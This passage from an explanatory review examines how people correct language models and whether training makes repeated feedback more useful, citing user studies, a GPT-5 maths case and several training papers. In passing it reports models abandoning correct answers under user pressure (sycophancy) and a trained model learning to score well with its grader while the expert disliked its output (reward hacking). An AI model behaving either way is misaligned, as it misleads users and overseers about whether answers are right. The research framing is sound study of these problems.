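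The study found friction in 49.7 percent of conversations, or about 124,000. The model alone caused 39 percent of it and the user alone 19 percent. Both contributed to the remaining 42 percent, typically because the user made a vague request and the model misread it.

Users took active steps to recover in 78.7 percent of the conversations with friction. About half the users who encountered friction tried a direct repair, such as correcting the model or supplying something it lacked, and 22 percent reworded their request. Less active users changed the subject, accepted what they had, or left the model to resolve the problem.

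The table shows how these conversations ended. Shao and colleagues report the share of productive outcomes for some responses and the share of unproductive outcomes for others. The "at most" figures are the remaining shares, which include some mixed outcomes.

| User's response | Productive | Unproductive |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging the model's reasoning | 81.5% | at most 18.5% |
| Asking for a simpler output | 80.3% | at most 19.7% |
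| Correcting a factual error | 76.8% | at most 23.2% |
| Clarifying questions of all kinds | 67.1% | at most 32.9% |
| Direct repairs of all kinds | 61.8% | at most 38.2% |
| Rewording the request | at most 80.2% | 19.8% |
| Rewording after removing an image | at most 59.6% | 40.4% |

Challenging the reasoning had the highest rate of productive outcomes. Shao and colleagues report that rewording led to unproductive outcomes more often than other kinds of response. Rewording was unproductive in 19.8 percent of cases and challenging the reasoning in at most 18.5 percent, so the gap between the two could be anywhere from about 1 percentage point to almost 20.

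### Productive conversations can end with wrong answers

The labelling model counted friction as productive if it led to clarification, refinement, deeper understanding or improved output. None of these requires a correct answer. Suppose a user wrongly insists that the office in the pencil problem keeps 16 pencils, and the model apologises and recalculates. The labelling model might well count this as refinement. Since models often abandon right answers under pressure, some of the 81.5 percent could be cases like this. In others, the user may have challenged a right answer and come to understand it, which is a good outcome but not a correction.

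The researchers checked the labels only lightly. For each question, they compared labels from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with their own on ten conversations from a public collection. The two sets agreed 56 percent of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until the labels matched on all ten. Because they tuned the instructions on those same conversations, the perfect match is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Even a perfect match on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 75 percent.

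People who challenge a model's reasoning probably also differ from people who reword their request. They may know the subject better, and they have at least found something specific to object to. Software debugging was also among the topics where friction was both common and often productive, and a programmer can run the code to see whether a correction worked. If many of the challenges came from debugging, their high success rate might be due more to running the code than to the challenges. The researchers had tables that linked any two labels, but separating these explanations would take a table that linked the response, the topic and the outcome.

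The results also don't show whether a second or fifth round of feedback helps. Clio generated one description of the user's response per conversation, so a user who reworded a request twice and then challenged the reasoning appears only once. Conversations were long enough for several rounds, averaging 6.5 turns on the least consequential tasks and 12.4 on high-stakes ones, but the results aren't broken down by turn. Users who gave up and opened a new chat also aren't identified as having restarted.

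The ranking is still plausible because it agrees with the controlled test of short user remarks, in which explaining a problem helped more than just saying "wrong". But the ranking is weak evidence that the same user would do better by switching from rewording to challenging.

### How often users give feedback

Estimates of how often people correct a model range from about 4 to 40 percent of conversations, largely because researchers count different things. The highest estimate comes from multiplying the two rates in the Stanford study, which shows that users met friction and actively responded to it in 39 percent of all conversations. That figure includes people who only pasted in a document that the model couldn't open.

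Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, counted explicit feedback by hand. One of them read 300 conversations from a public collection of a million chats with 25 models, choosing only chats that went beyond the first reply. Of the 223 that remained after removing offensive and non-English ones, 77 contained feedback, or 35 percent. They contained 101 separate pieces of feedback:

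| What the user did | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeated or reworded the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Said the answer was wrong and explained what to change | 18 |
| Said only that the answer was wrong | 13 |
| Praised the answer or thanked the model | 9 |

Only the 18 corrections that explained what was wrong resemble the feedback in most of the experiments with people. Users were twice as likely to repeat themselves as to give such an explanation. Corrections with an explanation occurred in at most 8 percent of the conversations, and only a third of the million chats went beyond the first reply, so they probably occurred in fewer than 3 percent of all chats.

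The lowest estimate of how often users give feedback comes from WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4 percent of which contained feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and describes much of the feedback as vague, with remarks such as "The flow is not natural".

Automatic counts of feedback are rough. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model look for feedback in conversations they had already labelled, it marked 134 passages, only 58 of which matched the 101 that the human reader had found. WildFeedback used a different method, but a low count there could still partly reflect missed feedback.

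Users may have become more willing to correct models as the models improved. In a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators found 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. The newer conversations had about 41 pieces of feedback per 100, not counting praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people expect more of newer models and talk to them more naturally. But the two groups of users differed, and one comparison between two datasets can't establish a trend.

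In the Stanford study, people reworked the model's output most often on consequential tasks, one level below high stakes. On high-stakes tasks they reworked and criticised it less, and 21 percent mainly asked for explanations, up from 11 percent. Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken human oversight where it matters most. Asking for an explanation can be a first step towards finding a mistake, but the labels don't show whether users went on to look for one.

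### Why people stop after two or three tries

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research, and five mostly asked simpler questions.

Many participants tolerated few failed attempts. One stopped giving feedback when the model got basic things wrong "more than twice", and another abandoned a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. A third participant said that if a kind of task had taken seven prompts, "I probably won't even try anymore". All of the less experienced users tended to give up, and some hadn't known that they could give feedback.

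The researchers grouped the obstacles into four barriers:

- **Common ground:** The model loses track of the goal, so users have to keep restating it. Ten of the 16 participants described this problem.
- **Verifiability:** Users can't easily tell whether an answer is right or whether the model has followed their feedback. One described checking only the overall structure as a "gut check".
- **Communication:** Users know that something is wrong but struggle to say what, and the model rarely asks.
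- **Informativeness:** The model leaves things out or changes too much, while users write only a few words because a fuller comment takes effort.

These barriers make later rounds of feedback less attractive. A person who has just failed to explain a problem must find a better explanation, then check another long answer to see whether it helped. The participants' accounts also fit the experiments on long conversations. One participant said that after two or three comments, the model reworked its earlier answers instead of finding new directions.

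Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a better interface would lead to better feedback. Their program, FeedbackGPT, let users attach comments to a passage, undo a change, compare two versions side by side, and open a separate discussion where the model generated questions to clarify their feedback. Twenty people used it for one writing task and ordinary ChatGPT for another, spending at least 20 minutes on each.

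| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Users' rating of the finished text, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Users' rating of their own productivity, out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 |

Feedback became longer, more specific and more closely tied to the goal. It also became slightly clearer, but that gain could be due to chance. Part of the added length may be highlighted text that the program inserted into users' messages.

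Better feedback did not noticeably improve the participants' opinion of the result. Nobody else judged the finished texts, so they may have improved in ways the participants didn't notice. Nine of the 20 participants said the burden of finding the right feedback was still on them. The tasks, such as writing a fellowship application, had no correct answer and depended on personal facts that only the user knew. Correcting a proof is difficult in a different way, because the person has to work out what is wrong as well as say it.

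### Two theorems and four corrections

Few reports by mathematicians record every correction and the model's response to it. *Mathematical research with GPT-5* (2025) does so for an experiment by Diez, da Maia and Nourdin. The three specialize in the Malliavin–Stein method, which measures how close a random quantity is to a normal distribution (the bell curve).

An earlier paper had proved that certain sums of two random quantities approach a normal distribution when their *fourth cumulant* approaches zero. For a sum *Z* with mean 0 and variance 1, this number is

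$$\kappa_4(Z) = E[Z^4] - 3$$

and it is exactly zero for a normal distribution. The earlier theorem didn't say how fast the sums approach it. Diez and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a bound on the distance that depended only on the fourth cumulant. They had found no published answer, though they thought this was because nobody had looked, not because the problem was especially hard.

After about three minutes, GPT-5 produced a largely correct result using suitable methods. But its argument used a wrong formula for a covariance (a measure of how two quantities vary together), an error that could have invalidated the proof. The mathematicians corrected it in two steps. They then opened a new conversation, partly because they feared the long history might hurt performance, and asked for a similar theorem about a different kind of random process. That answer missed a useful fact, and they again needed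 two attempts to correct it.

| Theorem | The mathematicians' message | GPT-5's response |
|---|---|---|
| First | Asked it to check the covariance formula and give details | Another wrong formula, with a wrong explanation |
| First | Quoted the false equation behind the formula and asked why it should hold | Admitted the mistake and gave a correct formula |
| Second | Asked whether anything in a paper they had provided showed that the covariance is always positive | "Short answer: no" |
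| Second | Asked about equation 2.4 in that paper | Correctly derived the missing fact from the equation |

In both cases, the first round of feedback failed and the second helped. The successful messages told GPT-5 exactly where to look but didn't give the corrected step. Similarly, in the experiments with small models, saying where a correction belonged produced much of the benefit of editing the text directly.

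Two cases can't show how much of the improvement came from the more precise wording. In both, the precise message came second, so GPT-5 also had another chance to find the answer. The mathematicians didn't rerun either conversation with the same vague question asked twice. They also didn't object to a correct step to see whether GPT-5 would defend it. They said its admission of the mistake wasn't surprising, because it usually agreed with them. The new formula counts as evidence only because they could check it.

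The people correcting the model also needed a good deal of knowledge. For the first correction, they had to recognise a false equation in a long derivation. For the second, they had to suspect that the missing fact was true and know which equation implied it. Someone who could only sense that the argument was incomplete would probably have stopped at the vague question and might have believed the confident "no".

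Careful checking doesn't catch everything, either. The finished paper gives the bound on the distance from a normal distribution as

$$d(Z) \le \sqrt{6\,\kappa_4(Z)}$$

but the steps printed in the proof support only a weaker bound. If *X* and *Y* are the two parts of the sum, the distance is at most twice the square root of a variance *V*, and the proof's inequalities add up to

$$V \le \kappa_4(X) + \kappa_4(Y) + 12\,\mathrm{Cov}(X^2,Y^2)$$

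The proof also shows that

$$\kappa_4(Z) = \kappa_4(X) + \kappa_4(Y) + 6\,\mathrm{Cov}(X^2,Y^2)$$

None of the terms on the right is negative, so *V* is at most 2κ₄(*Z*), but the paper gives a bound of 1.5κ₄(*Z*). The printed steps therefore justify a bound with 8 under the square root instead of 6. The smaller constant might still be provable, and the error doesn't affect the main conclusion that the distance shrinks with the square root of the fourth cumulant. Three specialists corrected and published the proof with this error still in it.

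Diez and colleagues compared the work to supervising a junior assistant. They had expected such a tool to save time in the exploratory phase of a project, but found the opposite, because they had to verify everything and keep pointing out the model's mistakes to it. The model they used, GPT-5, is now well behind the best models, which make fewer mistakes of this kind. The time needed for checking may not have fallen as much, since someone who doesn't know where the errors are must still read the whole argument.

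### Research with and without an expert's guidance

The December 2026 proof of a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture involved a much stronger system and a much harder problem. In many number systems, a number can break down into primes in more than one way, and the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. The conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts statistical patterns in these groups. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano proved that for one family of number systems, the average size of a certain part of the class group is exactly 2, as predicted.

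According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a system of AI agents called Cogentic produced both the initial discovery and the later advances under Pagano's guidance. Pagano also used a second mathematical agent, Aletheia 2. The account doesn't include details of the guidance. Pagano might have chosen the problem, suggested a line of attack, rejected bad ideas or pointed out errors in drafts, and only the last would be feedback on reasoning in the sense used here. Without a record of the individual messages, we can't tell how many rounds there were or which helped.

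Cogentic has also produced results without such guidance. A week earlier, Google posted six of its papers in one day, including a faster proven method for factoring whole numbers. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people contributed nothing beyond the initial prompt. These results show that new mathematics no longer requires expert feedback, but because the problems were different, they don't show whether the class-group proof needed Pagano's guidance.

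OpenAI provided much more evidence of this in October 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them with little or no human feedback.

That percentage is useful because it includes the failures. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) also reports failures, on a much smaller scale. FirstProof was a challenge with ten set problems and a time limit. Working without human help, Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini 3 Deep Think, solved six of them according to most of the experts consulted, who disagreed about one. Since the problems were fixed in advance, the team couldn't leave out the four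 that Aletheia failed to solve.

Expert-guided research has no comparable success rate, because we know of some problems that experts and models solved together but not how many they attempted. OpenAI's remaining problems, which number more than 3,600, would allow a fair test. Experts could comment on the model's failed attempts at one random sample, while the model retried another sample the same number of times without comments. The difference in success rates would show how much the comments helped. We would also have to weigh that difference against the experts' time.

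The manuscripts produced without rounds of feedback still contained errors for people to find. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after posting because of a sign error. A reader who can locate such an error gives the model a specific mistake to correct, as happened when the Malliavin–Stein corrections succeeded.

### Failed attempts leave fewer reports

Experts have little reason to write about a model's proof that stayed wrong after repeated corrections, so published reports make feedback look more effective than it is.

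Suppose each comment has a 20 percent chance of fixing a proof, and experts give up after five failed comments. About a third of attempts then fail. If only the successful attempts lead to a report, those reports contain 2.6 comments on average, and the last comment always works. Someone who calculated the fix rate from the reports would get 39 percent, almost twice the true figure.

Reports of success can also make detailed comments look better than they are. People tend to add detail after a vague comment has failed, and they stop once the model gets the answer right. The last and most detailed comment then gets the credit, even if another vague comment would have worked as well at that point. The four Malliavin–Stein corrections fit this pattern.

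Diez and colleagues reduced the bias by publishing both the comments that worked and those that failed, and by reporting that they lost time on the experiment. But they chose a field they knew very well and a problem they didn't consider particularly difficult, and they ended up with two theorems. An equally careful record of a failure would be more informative now than a record of another success, especially if it showed whether the model kept repeating one mistake or made a new one after each correction.

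## Can training make later rounds more useful?

In the formula for the feedback loop, the model *M* stays the same in every round. Training changes *M*, which could make feedback more useful in two ways. It could teach the model to use comments better within a conversation, which might delay the plateau that usually follows the first few rounds. Developers could also repeatedly retrain the model on feedback and collect new feedback on each version, in the hope that each cycle improves its answers further.

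Researchers have tested both ideas, but mostly without human feedback. Five of the seven studies below used feedback from a program or another model. The other two trained models on comments from people, but only once each, and reasoning problems weren't their main subject.

### Practising with a teacher

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, researchers at Google DeepMind treated the use of comments as a skill that a model can practise. Their method turns a maths problem with a known answer into a conversation between two models:

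1. The student attempts the problem, and a program checks the answer.
2. If the answer is right, the student receives a reward of 1 and the conversation ends.
3. If it is wrong, a teacher that can see the solution comments on the mistake without revealing the answer. The student then tries again with the whole conversation in view.
4. If the student runs out of turns, the reward is 0.
5. After many conversations, reinforcement learning adjusts the student's weights to make the kinds of replies that earned rewards more likely.

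The teacher can be a copy of the student, since its advantage comes from having the solution. This makes it easy to generate the conversations from any collection of problems with checkable answers.

The researchers compared practising with a teacher's comments to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model gets one attempt per problem and no comments. Both improved the small model Gemma 3 12B's first answers on olympiad-level maths by about the same amount. But the model that had practised with a teacher moved further ahead with each additional round of comments.

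They then trained the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths alone and tested it on other subjects, again with a teacher commenting. The table shows its scores in percent.

| Task | Before training | After single-attempt training | After training with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming contests | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

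Single-attempt training on maths made almost no difference on these tasks. Training with a teacher helped on all three, though two thirds of the total gain came from the language puzzles. Each conversation ended at the first right answer, so the scores combine better first answers with better use of comments. They also can't be used to measure how often further comments would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

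The trained model was also tested on ten tasks in which it acted over several turns but received no comments. It beat the original model on eight of them, and its average score across all ten was nearly 5 points higher. Two tasks accounted for about two thirds of this gain: solving a maze, where the score rose from 75 to 87.5, and sorting words into hidden groups, where it rose from 53 to 72. Scores fell slightly on code editing and on a word-chain game. On a circuit-decoding task, the trained model did better than the original but worse than the model trained on single attempts.

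One of the paper's examples compares the trained and original versions of Gemini on a differential equation. The problem asks for the solution's behavior when *z* is large, and the right answer is 1 + 1/√*z*. Both versions first answered −1/*z*, based on the false assumption that the solution shrinks to zero. The trained version dropped that assumption after one comment and reached the right answer after another. The original version rejected a correct hint about the assumption and repeated −1/*z* after the next comment.

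However, that second comment was a poor one, a request for a small correction to −1/*z* that would have left the main term of the answer unchanged. Because the two versions received different comments, the example exaggerates the difference between the versions.

The researchers also trained a student to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution. At test time, this student criticised its own answers and scored higher than a model that received comments from a teacher that had the solution. If other experiments confirm this, training could eventually let a model get some of the benefit of an outside commenter by criticising its own answers.

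### Training with only "try again"

Training a model on single attempts can make it worse at retrying. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way and gave it five tries at each problem. On about 70 percent of the problems it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

They explain this with the chance that two independent answers to the same question agree:

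$$\sum_y q(y)^2$$

Suppose a model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Two attempts then agree 38 percent of the time. If training concentrates the probabilities at 90, 5 and 5 percent, they agree about 82 percent of the time. This is fine when the favoured answer is right, but when it is wrong, another attempt will rarely produce a different answer.

Their remedy was to train on several turns, with software adding only "try again" after each wrong answer. The reward was

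$$R = \gamma^{t} - \lambda\left(1-\frac{E}{T}\right)$$

where *t* is the turn on which the model first answers correctly, *T* is the number of turns it used and *E* is the number of different answers it gave. The first term is zero if the model never succeeds. With γ = 0.5, a right answer on the first turn earns twice as much as one on the second. The second term penalises repeated answers, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

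The table shows how many problems Qwen2.5-3B solved within five tries, in percent. Both kinds of training used only maths problems.

| Test | Before training | After single-attempt training | After "try again" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths of the kind used in training | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
| Grade-school maths | 68.0 | 93.0 | 95.3 |
| Questions applying theorems | 28.3 | 32.0 | 40.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 51.6 | 50.1 | 52.3 |
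| General knowledge (MMLU) | 75.2 | 66.8 | 85.2 |

Much of the gain on general knowledge probably came from eliminating wrong options, since these questions usually have four options and the model had five tries. Even after training, the model scored only 52 percent on the science questions, far below what guessing by elimination would achieve. The gains on maths, where elimination hardly helps, are better evidence that training can make later rounds more useful.

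Training with up to ten turns was no better than training with up to five. Replacing the words "try again" with a blank message lowered the best success rate by more than 8 percent, perhaps because the phrase at least signals that the last answer was wrong.

### Comments on problems the model always fails

A common form of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. Attempt *i* receives the score

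$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where *r*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *r̄* is the average over all attempts at the problem. The denominator is their standard deviation. Training favours attempts with positive scores over those with negative ones. If every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from, so the model learns nothing from the problems it finds hardest.

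*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used comments to get training started on these problems. When all eight attempts at a problem failed, GPT-4o read the attempts and described the earliest mistake and how to fix it, without giving the answer. The software inserted this comment at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model made eight new attempts. If they all failed again, GPT-4o commented once more.

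The comments don't have to work often, because the model can learn from one success in eight attempts. If a comment raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 1 to 20 percent, the chance of at least one success in eight rises from 8 to 83 percent. If all eight new attempts succeeded, the researchers instead trained the model to prefer them to the eight earlier failures.

The method improved the models' first answers, without any comments at test time. Across eight tests of maths, science and general reasoning, Qwen3-4B averaged 68.4 percent, compared with 61.2 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. To see whether the method also made comments more useful, we can compare the gain from one round of GPT-4o's comments after each kind of training. The last column, calculated from the published averages, gives the net gain as a share of the answers that were wrong at first.

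| Model | Training | First answer | After one round of comments | Net share of errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 39.6% | 43.8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MulFeRL | 46.3% | 51.7% | 10% |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 61.2% | 64.8% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | MulFeRL | 68.4% | 72.1% | 12% |

Most of the improvement was in the first answer. For Qwen3-4B, a round of comments added 3.7 points after MulFeRL and 3.5 after ordinary training. The models may have become somewhat better at using comments, because the net share of errors fixed rose even though the errors left after MulFeRL were probably harder. But about nine in ten errors remained uncorrected after the round.

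Li and colleagues also varied the number of comment rounds in training from zero to five. The first few rounds brought rapid gains, but further rounds added little while training time kept rising. More rounds at test time also helped, but those gains levelled off on the theorem questions. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o's comments had become the main limit by then.

The quality of the comments during training strongly affected the results. When the smaller Qwen3-1.7B wrote them, Qwen3-4B averaged 61.3 percent, no better than with ordinary training. When an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B wrote them, the average was 65.6 percent, so useful comments don't have to come from a stronger model. GPT-4o's comments raised the average to 68.4 percent. Training directly on GPT-4o's own outputs, at about the same cost, reached 66.2 percent, so part of the benefit of its comments may come from access to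 a stronger model in any form.

All three training methods share a weakness. They gave the models feedback only when the models were wrong, so the models had no chance to learn when to reject it. A model that changed its answer after every comment would never lose a reward by doing so. The Google DeepMind researchers ask whether such training encourages sycophancy, but leave the question to future work.

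Li and colleagues found some evidence that inaccurate comments can mislead a trained model. They tested a version of their method that put comments in the prompt instead of in the model's reasoning. Qwen3-4B averaged 66.8 percent on first answers with this version. One round of accurate comments raised the average to 70.2 percent, but comments that treated right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right lowered it to 63.9 percent. We don't know whether the model was more or less easily misled before training.

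### Does practice over several turns do harm?

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, concluded the opposite. Despite the title, the feedback came from software, which sent the same message after each wrong answer. The message told the model that its answer was wrong or badly formatted and asked it to reflect and try again.

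They trained Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school maths with three reward schemes:

- **Equal reward, all answers:** a right answer earned 1 on any turn, and training reinforced every answer in the conversation, including the wrong ones.
- **Equal reward, last answer only:** a right answer again earned 1 on any turn, but training reinforced only that final answer.
- **Shrinking reward:** a right answer earned 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third.

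In conversations of up to eight turns, the models trained on several turns did about as well as a model trained on single attempts. They did worse than that model when each made eight separate attempts with no conversation. The gap was clear with both equal-reward schemes and much smaller with the shrinking reward.

The next table sets this result beside the others. "Better" and "worse" are in comparison with single-attempt training.

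| Study | Feedback during training | First or separate answers | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | "Try again" | Better | Better |
| Liu, Song and colleagues | A fixed message that the answer is wrong | Worse, but less so with a shrinking reward | About the same |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o's comments on failed attempts | Better | Better |
| *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* | Comments from a teacher with the solution | About the same on Gemma | Better |

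The two studies that used bare verdicts as feedback conflict less than their titles suggest. Both trained Qwen2.5-3B, and on grade-school maths Liu, Wang and colleagues also found only a small gain over several turns, from 93.0 to 95.3 percent. A model that already solves 93 percent of the problems has little to gain from extra turns, however it was trained. Liu, Wang and colleagues found larger gains on harder tests, which Liu, Song and colleagues didn't use.

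Liu, Song and colleagues object that the "try again" study compared conversations with independent attempts. In a conversation, the model can see which answers it has already tried, so it has an advantage that doesn't come from training. This is a fair criticism of the study's main comparison. But Liu, Wang and colleagues also gave the same five-turn test to models trained with one, five and ten turns, and the multi-turn models again beat the single-turn one, by more than 6 percent at their best.

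The critics' comparison also has a problem, because they tested at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely words every time. Eight separate attempts should then be nearly identical and probably score about the same as one. The model trained on single attempts scored about the same over eight separate attempts as it did over eight turns. Telling it that it was wrong for seven more turns therefore seems to have added almost nothing, which is what we would expect if the model kept repeating itself.

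First answers improved in one study and apparently got worse in the other. Different rewards are a likely reason. If a right answer gets the same reward on the eighth turn as on the first, training gives the model little incentive to be right immediately. The "try again" method normally used a reward that halves with each turn, and in the critical study most of the harm disappeared when the reward also shrank with each turn. The two studies also used different training algorithms and problems, so rewards may not be the whole explanation.

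Liu, Song and colleagues also argue that a model doesn't need practice over several turns when earlier turns contain almost no information it needs for its next attempt. After a bare "wrong", for example, the model can redo the calculation. This argument doesn't apply when a comment explains the mistake, because the explanation is new information. Single-attempt training fell short with such comments, as Gemini's results on unfamiliar tasks show.

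### Repeated cycles of feedback and retraining

The second question is whether developers can keep improving a model by collecting new feedback after each period of training, which is different from teaching it to use comments within a conversation. Ye and Benton studied this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), using two tasks without objectively correct answers. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude Opus model commented on and scored each text in place of a human expert.

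Expert comments are expensive, and reinforcement learning needs a score for each of a very large number of outputs. Ye and Benton therefore built a grader from the model they were training and adjusted it to imitate the expert. The model trained against this grader, but after a while it learned to produce texts that the grader scored highly even though the expert disliked them. Ye and Benton then collected new comments from the expert, updated the grader and continued training.

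They measured success as a share of the largest improvement they could obtain:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score reached} - \text{starting score}}{\text{best score} - \text{starting score}}$$

The best score came from training directly on the expert's scores for roughly 100,000 texts. The table shows the gap recovered with different graders.

| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
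| Original grader, no expert comments | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with a rubric based on expert comments | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Grader retrained on expert comments | 80–100% | 100% |

Whether later cycles helped depended on how the researchers used the comments to change the grader. When they only rewrote its rubric (its written scoring instructions), nearly all the gain came in the first of four cycles on the stories and the first of three on the research plans. They suspect that once a model has trained against a grader, new instructions can no longer correct the grader's judgment enough.

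Retraining the grader's weights on new comments brought it back into closer agreement with the expert, and the model could keep improving. On research plans, this recovered the whole gap with a tenth of the expert feedback that direct training needed. On the stories, recovering the whole gap took about a third of the feedback, and recovering about 80 percent took a twentieth. The runs that used less feedback became unstable in later cycles, so the researchers cut them short.

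The expert's comments were more useful than its scores. A grader trained only on scores failed within 200 training steps in every cycle, even after fresh updates. A grader that learned from the comments without the scores did as well as one that learned from both. This fits the finding that a model benefits more from an explanation than from only being told it is wrong.

Even the least demanding retraining started with 3,000 expert comments and added 1,500 in each cycle. At five minutes per comment, the first batch would take one person 250 hours, which is feasible for a company.

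These results do not yet show that people could do the same. Claude Opus also judged the results, so "recovering the gap" means getting higher scores from Claude Opus, and even training directly on those scores eventually made the outputs too uniform. A human expert might be less consistent, or might notice faults that Claude Opus missed. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on tasks where there is no simple way to check the answer.

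### Training on comments from people

Real users already give a lot of feedback in their follow-up messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether this feedback could improve a model. They used GPT-4o-mini to find conversations in which a user was dissatisfied with an answer, then had it write a better answer to the original request, either with or without seeing the user's complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of these answers.

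The table compares the two kinds of rewritten answer after training. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from WildBench. The two tests use different scales.

| Model | Source of conversations | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
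| Vicuna | WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral | LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral | WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the complex ones. One possible reason is that the training examples left out the complaint. If a user asks for a birthday poem and then complains that it doesn't mention their dog, the model learns from the original request paired with an ideal answer that includes a dog. The researchers similarly suggest that learning to guess unstated wishes makes a model follow clear instructions less closely.

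The feedback was also noisy. Compared with the researchers' hand labels, about four in ten of the messages that GPT-4o-mini marked as feedback were not feedback, and it missed almost two thirds of the real cases. Some users also praised a model for going along with a harmful request, so rewarding praised answers could make a model less safe.

An earlier study, *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023), used careful comments from paid annotators. Jin, Mehri and colleagues collected 1,000 critiques of answers, each with a revised answer that followed the critique. They trained the open model Falcon-40B on these examples and had it revise ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions. With ties counted as half a win, the revised answers won 56.6 percent of GPT-4's comparisons with ChatGPT's originals after one revision, 61.9 percent after two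 and 65.9 percent after five.

The trained model wrote its own critiques in those five rounds, with no human involvement. The last three revisions together added 4 points, or about three of the 80 questions. Human judges preferred the first revision 58.2 percent of the time, close to GPT-4's figure, but only GPT-4 judged the later rounds. The model also did poorly at revising answers on maths and coding, which were missing from its training examples. The steady rise is therefore weak evidence that five rounds would improve a model's reasoning.

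Jin and colleagues also tested the model's critiques and revisions separately, using faulty answers that GPT-4 had written. ChatGPT gave the model's critiques 3.2 points out of 5 for covering the known faults. When the model was given a detailed critique instead, its revisions scored 4.9 for following it. On these mostly non-mathematical questions, finding the fault was harder than revising the answer, and a person who could find it would have helped the model more than another round of its own criticism.
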